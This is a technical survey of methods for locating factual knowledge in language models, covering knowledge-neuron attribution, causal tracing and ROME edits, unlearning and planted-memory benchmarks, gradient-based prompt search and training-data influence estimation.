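Yu and Ananiadou use a vocabulary of four tokens to show why $h$ belongs in the score. Suppose the stream gives the tokens logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first token has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises this probability to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6 to the first and 4 to each of the others has the same effect, because only the differences between logits matter. Doubling the first neuron's activation raises the probability to 0.64. The amount a neuron adds to the answer's logit therefore doesn't determine its effect on the answer's probability.

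Yu and Ananiadou tested the method on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Silencing the ten highest-scoring neurons lowered the average probability of the right answer from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 Large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. Silencing the ten most active neurons raised that probability slightly in both models. The method also did better than six other scores that need only one pass, but they did not compare it with Integrated Gradients.

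This score covers only a neuron's direct effect on the answer. A neuron that detects "capital of" in an early layer may matter only because it helps activate a later neuron that promotes "Dublin". Yu and Ananiadou look for such neurons separately by taking the dot product of the earlier neuron's value with the later neuron's key. A large product means the earlier neuron helps activate the later one.

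### Several languages

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps Integrated Gradients but replaces the baseline of zero, since an activation of zero can itself carry information. The new baseline is the neuron's activation when a neutral token replaces one word of the prompt. The method computes a score for each word replaced this way and adds up the scores. The neutral token depends on the type of model, so the method works for both BERT-style and generative models.

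They tested it in English and Chinese on the multilingual models mBERT and mGPT. Their measure divides the change in a fact's probability by the change for an unrelated fact, then adds the ratios for silencing and for doubling. A result of 2 would mean the unrelated fact changed just as much.

| Model and language | Original method | New baseline |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English | 3.94 | 4.04 |
| mGPT, English | 5.21 | 5.60 |
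| mBERT, Chinese | 5.58 | 10.29 |
| mGPT, Chinese | 5.44 | 7.86 |

The new method helped greatly in Chinese but only a little in English. In mGPT, knowledge neurons appeared in the early and middle layers as well as near the top.

Chen and colleagues also found pairs of knowledge neurons in which silencing either one had little effect but silencing both greatly lowered the answer's probability. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons. Such pairs behave like the earlier function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, where either input alone is enough. If the score measured the effect of silencing one neuron alone, both members of a pair would score close to zero. Chen and colleagues looked only among neurons that had passed the attribution threshold, so they may have missed many more pairs.

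To find neurons that express a fact in any language, they took the neurons that the English and Chinese searches had in common. With more languages, fewer neurons survive such a comparison. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, therefore replaced the strict overlap with a penalty for inconsistency. Across different wordings in one language, a neuron's score is

$$s = \alpha_1 \times \text{mean} - \alpha_2 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

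where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are chosen weights. With both equal to 1, a neuron that scores 0.5 on each of three prompts gets 0.5 overall, while one that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0 gets only 0.13 despite having the same mean. A second step combines the languages in the same way.

Cao and colleagues applied this to 7,849 facts in seven languages and four models. They tried to erase facts by setting the selected neurons' value vectors to zero. In mGPT, this worked in 57% of cases, compared with 34% for random neurons, but only 8% of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. In Llama 3 8B, it worked in 68% of cases, and 10% of unrelated answers stayed the same. Because so many unrelated answers changed, most of the erasures can't count as removing one fact. Cao and colleagues attribute the damage to the relatively large number of neurons they had to edit.

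### Neurons compared with learned features

Part of this damage may occur because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *The Knowledge Microscope* compared knowledge neurons with sparse autoencoder features in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Chen and colleagues selected the neurons by attribution, using the baseline they introduced in 2023, and the features by activation. Removing the selected features from the residual stream lowered the answer's probability by about 85%, which was 1.9 times as much as silencing the selected neurons did.

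The comparison somewhat favors features over neurons, because reconstruction errors may account for some of the drop for features. A feature of the residual stream can also represent far more than what a single sublayer computes, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, because features of the feed-forward activations did nearly as well.

Chen and colleagues also tested the erasure of invented private information, such as social security numbers, which they had first trained into the models. For the features, they located the corresponding weights and set those to zero, so the edited models ran without an autoencoder and reconstruction error could not affect the result. These are the approximate shares of questions:

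| Outcome after erasure | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer gives the private information | 65% | 80% |
| It also fails to give it when the question is reworded | 25% | 70% |
| It still answers unrelated questions correctly | 20% | 70% |

The second row suggests that the selected neurons expressed a fact under one wording but were often unnecessary under another. This undermines the paraphrase filter's assumption that all wordings of a fact rely on the same neurons. Features did much better on both rewording and side effects.

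Features were also easier to interpret than neurons. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe what activated each unit and then predict its activations on new examples. The predictions correlated with the actual activations at about 0.6 for features, roughly four times the figure for neurons. However, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a smaller gap.

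### The same method finds grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the selected neurons are specific to facts. They ran the same search in BERT for a rule of grammar, the agreement between "this", "that", "these" or "those" and the noun that follows. They used 1,000 sentences containing the same pair of words in place of several wordings of one fact.

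The search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every pair with "these" or "those". The singular neuron appeared for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". Neither appeared for pairs of the other grammatical number. Silencing the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, although the search had not included them.

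It also lowered the probability of "scattered". The word isn't grammatically plural, since one can say "scattered rioting", but it often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. They argue that feed-forward neurons store "token expression patterns" and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

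Silencing these neurons rarely changed BERT's choice between the correct word and the incorrect one. The largest reported effect was a drop in accuracy from 100% to 94.8%. In earlier results on facts, edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Defenders can answer parts of this criticism. Finding grammar by the same method doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere, because a model has to learn grammar too and may store both in its feed-forward weights. Neurons can also have a substantial influence without changing the model's answer, as when the probability of "Dublin" falls from 0.50 to 0.35 and the next most likely answer is at 0.10. Backup neurons, like those in the degenerate pairs, could hide the rest of the effect.

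These replies support the claim that the neurons influence the answer, but they don't show that a few neurons hold the fact. If the answer keeps most of its probability without the selected neurons, the rest of the network must be supplying it. The word "scattered" is also a reason to label neurons cautiously, since a neuron that seems to express "capital of Ireland" may respond to any text in which "Dublin" is a likely word.

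### The same neurons for different facts

Balogh (2026) goes further in *Darkness Visible*, arguing that in the last feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 Small, neurons selected by this kind of attribution route information instead of storing facts. Balogh had singled out 27 of the sublayer's 3,072 neurons for their general roles, such as promoting common words like "the" and "in" or suppressing unlikely candidates.

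Balogh then scored the neurons with Integrated Gradients on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of these belonged to the group of 27, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons each appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If they stored particular facts, we would not expect the same ones to appear for Paris, Jupiter and the chemical symbol for gold. But these neurons make up only about a third of each list, and the rest could still be specific to a fact.

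Silencing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. According to Balogh, attention has already brought the answer into the residual stream, and these neurons push the prediction towards common words instead.

In BERT, silencing knowledge neurons instead raised the answer's probability. By completeness, silencing a neuron with a positive score should lower that probability, if the score measures that neuron alone. Balogh doesn't state whether the ranking used signed scores or absolute values. If it used absolute values, the top 20 could include neurons that suppress the answer, and the rise would be unsurprising. Dai and colleagues kept only neurons with large positive scores. Interactions between the 20 neurons could also explain part of the rise.

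The lack of a paraphrase filter in Balogh's description is a weak defense of the original method. A neuron that scores high for nearly every fact will probably score high for every wording of one fact, so the filter would keep it. Comparing different facts would reveal such a neuron. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, which is better evidence that the original method had not simply found general-purpose neurons.

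A stronger reason for caution is that the study covers only one layer of one small model from 2019, and Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT. Yu and Ananiadou searched all the layers of GPT-2 Large, a larger model from the same family, and found that silencing ten neurons roughly halved the answer's probability. They used a different score, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neurons that support the right answer clearly exist in such models.

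Balogh also tested whether the last feed-forward sublayer could produce the answer by itself. Its output ranked the right token among the top ten for only 18 of 160 factual prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. This is good evidence that GPT-2 Small doesn't retrieve capitals in this sublayer. The test doesn't rule out earlier sublayers, and Balogh accepts previous findings that feed-forward sublayers in the middle of a model promote correct answers.

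Using the difference between the logits for "Dublin" and "Paris" as the target output, rather than the probability of "Dublin", would help separate general neurons from specific ones. Neurons that promote common words like "the" can greatly affect the probability of "Dublin", but they would generally have little effect on the difference between the two logits.

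## Whether the located parts store the fact

Silencing a neuron can show that an answer depends on it, but not whether the neuron stores the fact or only passes it on. In a small two-step model, for example, a feed-forward layer looks up the capital, so that "Ireland" gives an activation $a = 1$ for Dublin. An attention head then copies this value to the end of the prompt, so $b = a$, and the logit for "Dublin" is $4b$. Setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero lowers the logit from 4 to 0, and Gradient × Input gives both a score of 4. Yet only the feed-forward layer's weights contain anything about Ireland, and the head would copy a value for "Paris" in the same way.

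Testing other facts helps a little. Silencing the head damages the answer for every country, which suggests that the head isn't specific to Dublin. But the test can't distinguish a neuron that stores Ireland's capital from one that only recognizes the word "Ireland", because silencing either would leave the answer for France unchanged.

A second attribution method can't show whether the located parts store the fact either. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one method against the parts another has picked is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. In the two-step model, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly, yet both give the copying head the same rank as the layer that holds the fact. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence outside attribution, some by editing the weights where a fact is supposed to be and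 others by planting new information in weights they have chosen.

### Causal tracing and ROME

The best-known editing experiments start from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, run a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run the prompt normally, so that the model predicts "Seattle", and store the activations.
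2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its stored value. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's effect.

Averaged across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

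They tested this by rewriting facts with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one feed-forward sublayer as a memory that returns a value vector for each key. It takes a key $k_*$ that represents the subject, finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and adds a single matrix to the old one:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}$$

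Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from the keys in ordinary text, keeps the disturbance to other memories small. The edits worked, carried over to other wordings, and mostly left facts about other subjects unchanged. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle layers store facts.

### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where that fact has its largest tracing effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For many of the facts, the largest effects lay outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. Some effects peaked in the first three layers and others around layers 16 to 20.

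They measured an edit's success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores $0.49/0.98 = 0.5$. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between success and the tracing effect was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

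Part of this result may come from how easily ROME succeeds. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which leaves very little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation remained unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing did relatively well when the goal was to make the model give the right answer from a noisy subject, a task of little practical use that they designed to resemble causal tracing.

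The study covers short English prompts and two fairly small models, and it compares whole layers instead of neurons. Within those limits, it is strong evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit a fact.

### Overriding a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 4 to the logit for "Dublin". An edit in layer 6 that ends up adding 10 to the logit for "Paris" changes the answer without changing the weights in layers 16 to 20. ROME could override a fact this way. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes the method as adding a rank-one matrix to the original weights of one layer, so a fact stored in any other layer remains there after the edit.

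If the override explanation is right, causal tracing could still be right about a fact's location even though edits work elsewhere. However, the explanation also undermines the original argument for ROME. If an edit can override a fact from almost any layer, its success in the middle layers is hardly evidence that the fact was there. Hase and colleagues interpret causal tracing as showing where activations carry information about the answer, which concerns transmission as much as storage.

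Nobody has confirmed the override explanation in these experiments. Hase and colleagues find it somewhat surprising because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and they cite evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues had cited the opposite finding, that layers can be swapped with little effect, when they conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact.

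The evidence that strong edits can work from arbitrary places is better for a broader behaviour, truthfulness. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used a linear probe to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. Adding a fixed direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same to random heads worked much worse. But when Wang and Veitch trained the edits instead, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The chosen heads' earlier advantage had come from using a weak edit. These results may not apply to individual facts, because a general tendency such as truthfulness may be easier to shift from anywhere than one fact about Ireland.

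### Forgetting in the right place

Unlearning means training a model to lose selected information while keeping the rest. Many methods first locate the information in particular weights and then train only those weights, in the hope of doing less damage. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of choosing the weights in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, after training both models on questions about invented authors. One ranks the value vectors of feed-forward neurons by activation. The other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, use gradients. WAGLE multiplies each weight by the gradient of the forgetting loss, which is Gradient × Input applied to weights, and adjusts the result to protect what the model should keep.

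Lee and colleagues used each method to select 10% of the value vectors, then trained only those vectors to make the model forget. They scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention, where higher is better. On Llama, the best of the three methods scored 0.525 and random selection scored 0.529. On OLMo, the scores were 0.542 and 0.582.

The methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built a case where they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the authors it should remember, then taught it the remaining authors by changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. Next, they made it forget those remaining authors by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%. The choice of vectors made no detectable difference. With one common unlearning method on Llama, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the same vectors and 0.625 for the different ones.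 Across all 16 such comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, every p-value was above 0.3.

Overriding could explain this too, because the measures assess only the model's output. One of them records how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest. Lee and colleagues trained each feed-forward layer's output to match that of a model that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. Changing the wrong vectors produced about as close a match as changing the right ones. So changes in the wrong place can imitate forgetting inside the network as well as in its answers.

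A location can also go out of date during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning and found that the important components kept shifting. The feed-forward components moved much less than the attention components, so this is a smaller problem for methods that look for facts in feed-forward layers.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

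Planting information in a model can test localization directly, without asking whether the location is useful for anything. It resembles planting a shortcut in an image classifier, except that the researcher also chooses which weights learn it. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used language models trained on older data and 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors across all layers and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether localization methods could find the corresponding neurons.

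They compared five methods:

- Integrated Gradients, as in the search for knowledge neurons.
- A ranking by activation.
- Zero-Out, which silences each neuron separately.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete, two methods adapted from network pruning. These learn a mask that scales down as many neurons as possible while the model can still produce the sentence, and they select the neurons that the mask keeps.

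All five methods did far better than chance, and the pruning methods did best. Chang and colleagues compared them with Integrated Gradients in 24 settings. Slimming found significantly more of the planted neurons in all 24, and Hard Concrete in 23. When 0.1% of the neurons held the sentence and each method could select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found over 80% of them in three of the four models. Random selection would find about 0.5%. But because each method selects five times as many neurons as there are to find, one that finds 80% of them is right about only 16% of its selections.

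Some of the wrong picks may be neurons that influence the output. Producing the new sentence depends partly on the model's old weights, for example to get the grammar right, so an attribution method can correctly identify those neurons as important. The benchmark counts them as errors because they don't store the new information. It therefore tests storage, unlike the silencing experiments on knowledge neurons.

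#### Deleting text the model already knew

Planted sentences may not resemble what a model learns in ordinary training, so Chang and colleagues built a second benchmark from text that models had already memorized, including poems, Bible verses, web addresses and postal addresses. They silenced the neurons each method selected for one passage, then measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also measured the damage to the other memorized passages. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after silencing 0.5% of neurons:

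| Method | GPT-2 XL, target | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia 6.9B, target | Pythia 6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activation | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Integrated Gradients did the least damage to other passages, but largely because it erased less of the target passage. With 0.1% of Pythia's neurons silenced, Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target passage and 3.8 points on the others. Integrated Gradients did about the same with five times as many neurons silenced.

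Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods do better because they learn to mask many neurons together, while the others score each neuron separately. The results for Zero-Out support this. It measures the exact effect of silencing each neuron, but it wasn't the best method for silencing many at once. Occlusion-1 does poorly on large sets of pixels for the same reason.

The selected neurons weren't specific to one passage. Silencing those for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and silencing those for one quotation damaged others, across poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method failed to separate the passages, or the model uses some of the same neurons for all of them. In GPT-2 XL, silencing neurons spread over 47 layers erased much more than silencing the same number in any single layer except the first, where silencing damaged every passage. This suggests that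 the memory is spread across layers, although silencing can't show how many of the neurons store it and how many only transmit it.

The two benchmarks ranked the methods in nearly the same order, which makes the artificial one more credible. But both use word-for-word memorization, and we may learn little about a fact that the model can express in many wordings by studying the neurons behind one memorized sentence.

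These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found localization no better than random selection. The results probably differ because the interventions do. Silencing random neurons has almost no effect, but training can adapt randomly chosen weights to the task. As with the truthfulness edits, location matters much less when training has optimized the intervention than when the intervention is crude.

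### Planting personal details in random weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted information on a larger scale in LACUNA, a set of test models published in July 2026. They further trained two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, scattered individually through most of the network. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorize enough to be useful.

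Unlearning methods then had to erase details of people in three of the groups and keep those in the other three. To see whether a method had changed the right weights, Boglioni and colleagues compared weights that held the unwanted groups with weights that didn't. The localization score is the probability that a random weight of the first kind shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight of the second kind. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of measuring change and reported the most favourable one for each method. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

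| Method | Tokens of erased addresses still correct | Localization score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit builds on ROME and edits layers that earlier causal tracing had suggested. MemFlex, which Lee and colleagues also tested, uses gradients to choose parts of the network. SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers without locating anything. OracleGrad received the correct location in advance, so its high score doesn't show that it can find the location.

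SimNPO removed most of the addresses from the model's answers while changing weights almost indiscriminately, which fits the override explanation. The results also fit when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the erased addresses. They recovered the fewest from OracleGrad and large shares from AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Phone numbers and driver's licences were exceptions to this pattern, because SimNPO resisted their recovery as well as OracleGrad did.

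Location may have mattered here and not for Lee and colleagues because it affects how durable the forgetting is, and they measured forgetting without trying to reverse it. But OracleGrad also used a different training objective from the other methods, so the evidence is incomplete. Applying OracleGrad's objective to the wrong weights and then attempting recovery would show how much of the durability comes from the location.

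*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports a similar pattern for concepts that two models had learned in ordinary training. Unlearning methods hardly changed the weight vectors that encoded a concept and mostly suppressed them when the model ran. Removing the vectors directly did remove the knowledge. The researchers had to find these vectors, so their location is less certain than in LACUNA, but the models learned the information in a more natural way.

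LACUNA tests unlearning methods, so a poor score doesn't mean that gradient attribution would fail to find the planted weights. MemFlex is the only one of the four that uses gradients to choose a location, and it chooses whole modules, which can't separate out weights scattered at random through all of them. Boglioni and colleagues also checked the precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the parts each could edit and found it no better, but they didn't rank individual weights by Integrated Gradients or a similar score.

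Random placement may also differ from natural storage. When Boglioni and colleagues let training change every weight, as ordinary training can, the models memorized more of the personal details. Each region also held the details of about 200 people on average, so even a method with a perfect score would locate only the group, not one person's address. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorizes to chosen weights during training, so nobody has to search for it afterwards.

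## Gradient-guided search for prompts and training documents

Gradients can also guide a search outside the network, either for a prompt that makes the model produce a fact or for the training documents from which the model learned it. A model may fail to complete "The capital of Ireland is" but give the right answer to another wording, so Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, treat the result from any single prompt as a lower bound on what the model knows. They raised accuracy on a standard set of fill-in-the-blank facts from 31.1% to 39.6% by mining and paraphrasing prompts.

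### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used gradients to write the prompts. For each relation, such as a country and its capital, the prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens, and a blank for the answer. The trigger tokens are the same for every subject. The search improves them one at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of the right answers' log probability with respect to the embedding of one trigger token.
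2. For every token in the vocabulary, multiply this gradient by the change in embedding that swapping in the token would cause.
3. Run the model with each of the highest-scoring tokens, and keep the one that makes the right answers most likely.

The second step uses the same first-order estimate as attribution patching. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the gradient is $(0.5, 2)$, and the current token's embedding is $(1, 0)$. Switching to a token at $(0, 1)$ changes the embedding by $(-1, 1)$, so the estimated gain is $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$. Switching to a token at $(3, 0)$ changes it by $(2, 0)$, for an estimated gain of 1. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. The third step checks the estimates for the shortlisted tokens only, with a separate run for each.

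Shin and colleagues optimized the prompts on up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, then tested them on different facts. To keep answers out of the prompts, they excluded proper nouns and every token that was an answer in the training facts. BERT completed 43.3% of the test facts correctly with the optimized prompts, compared with 31.1% with handwritten prompts and 34.1% with the best single mined prompts. The optimized prompts rarely look like language. For the position an athlete plays, for example, the trigger tokens were "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

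### Recalling a fact or learning to guess it

That conclusion depends on the prompt only bringing out what BERT already knew. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* objected that optimizing a prompt is a form of training, so the prompt may encode which answers are common. "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of the test questions about continents, so a prompt that always produced it would get all of those right. Names can also reveal the answer, as "Chevrolet Impala" does for the car's maker. A simple classifier that counted words in the training facts, without any language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right.

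Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompts exploit such patterns by optimizing them for a copy of BERT with random weights, which contains no learned facts. They used their own method, OptiPrompt, which adjusts the trigger embeddings freely instead of choosing real tokens. On a slightly reduced test set, OptiPrompt got 50.8% of the facts right with the trained model and 19.9% with the random one. The random model's correct answers must all come from the facts used for optimization.

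AutoPrompt's 0% score with the random model doesn't rule out the objection, because a random network is harder to steer with real tokens. With the trained model, AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for official positions made BERT answer "bishop" for every person.

Zhong and colleagues then labeled a test fact "easy" if the word-counting classifier could predict it, or if a BERT could predict it after they randomized all its weights or only its embeddings and trained it on the same facts as the classifier. They labeled all other test facts "hard".

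| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 on hard ones, so much of its improvement may come from guessing. The split doesn't show which individual answers are guesses, because BERT may have stored an easy fact, and a hard fact may be predictable from a pattern that the classifiers missed. Still, OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on hard facts is reasonable evidence that BERT had stored some facts that the handwritten prompts didn't retrieve.

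Being able to produce a fact under only one odd prompt is also a weak kind of knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, such as the original text cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly however the question is phrased, including in the reverse direction. Optimized prompts can help show that a model has encoded a fact, provided they don't supply the answer themselves, but they can't show that the model knows it.

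### From one training step to a score

The search for documents instead aims to identify the training examples that taught a model to make a particular factual claim. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) call this fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*.

The simplest score comes from the effect of one training step. Let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on a document $z$, which is low when the model gives the document's words a high probability. A step of gradient descent on $z$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to

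$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Let $q$ be a test question together with its answer. If the step is small, the loss on $q$ changes by approximately the gradient times the change in the weights:

$$L(q, \theta') - L(q, \theta) \approx \nabla L(q)\cdot(\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

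The dot product of the two gradients therefore estimates how much training on the document makes the answer more likely, or less likely if the product is negative.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01, and the gradient for the question about Ireland's capital is $(2, 1)$. Document A has the gradient $(1, 1)$. Its dot product with the question's gradient is $2 + 1 = 3$, so a gradient step on A lowers the loss on "Dublin" by about 0.03. Document B has the gradient $(1, -3)$. Its dot product is $2 - 3 = -1$, so a step on B raises the loss by about 0.01.

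*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up such dot products over checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares TracIn to Integrated Gradients because TracIn divides the total change in loss during training among the training examples. In practice the division is only approximate. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which would be far too slow for real training.

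### What influence functions add

TracIn follows the training that took place, while influence functions estimate what would happen if the model were retrained without a given document. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics to modern machine learning.

When training on $n$ documents has reached a minimum, the documents' gradients cancel. Leaving out $z$ upsets the balance by $\nabla L(z)/n$, and the weights move until the gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on $H$, the Hessian of the average training loss with respect to the weights. The move is approximately $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)/n$, so the loss on $q$ rises by about

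$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The inverse Hessian reduces the score along directions where the training loss curves sharply, because moving the weights in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the other documents. In the two-weight model, if the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the inverse Hessian divides the first number of a gradient by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The table omits the factor $1/n$, which is the same for every document, and adds a long page, C. It also gives the cosine, which is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths.

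| Document | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | With inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| B | (1, −3) | −1 | −0.14 | −2.5 |
| C | (10, −5) | 15 | 0.60 | 0 |

The dot product ranks C first, mostly because its gradient is so large. Both corrections put A first.

The formula depends on assumptions that usually don't hold for neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that it requires a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but researchers rarely train networks to convergence. The usual fixes make the formula computable but also change what it estimates.

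### Searching a whole training corpus

For a large model, even the dot product is difficult to use. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, studied a model with 8 billion parameters and its full training set of 365 million web passages. Each passage has a gradient with billions of numbers, and the Hessian has the square of that. Their method, TrackStar, processes each gradient in four steps:

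1. Divide each number by its typical size during training, so that a few extreme weights don't dominate.
2. Multiply the gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to 65,536 numbers. Such a projection approximately preserves dot products.
3. Apply an approximate Hessian correction, estimated from the gradients of both passages and test questions. Including the questions reduces the effect of features that they all share, such as the wording of a template.
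4. Scale the result to length 1, which turns the dot product into a cosine.

The program has to do this only once per passage and can reuse the results for every question. The stored results take up 87 terabytes.

### Gradients against text search

BM25, a standard text search method, is a simple alternative to gradient-based fact tracing and does not use the model. It ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

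Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on sentences that stated facts. For each fact the model learned from them, they ranked candidate sentences. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. If that sentence ranks first for one fact and fourth for another, the result is $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. BM25 reached 0.78 and TracIn at most 0.62, with only a few hundred candidates per fact.

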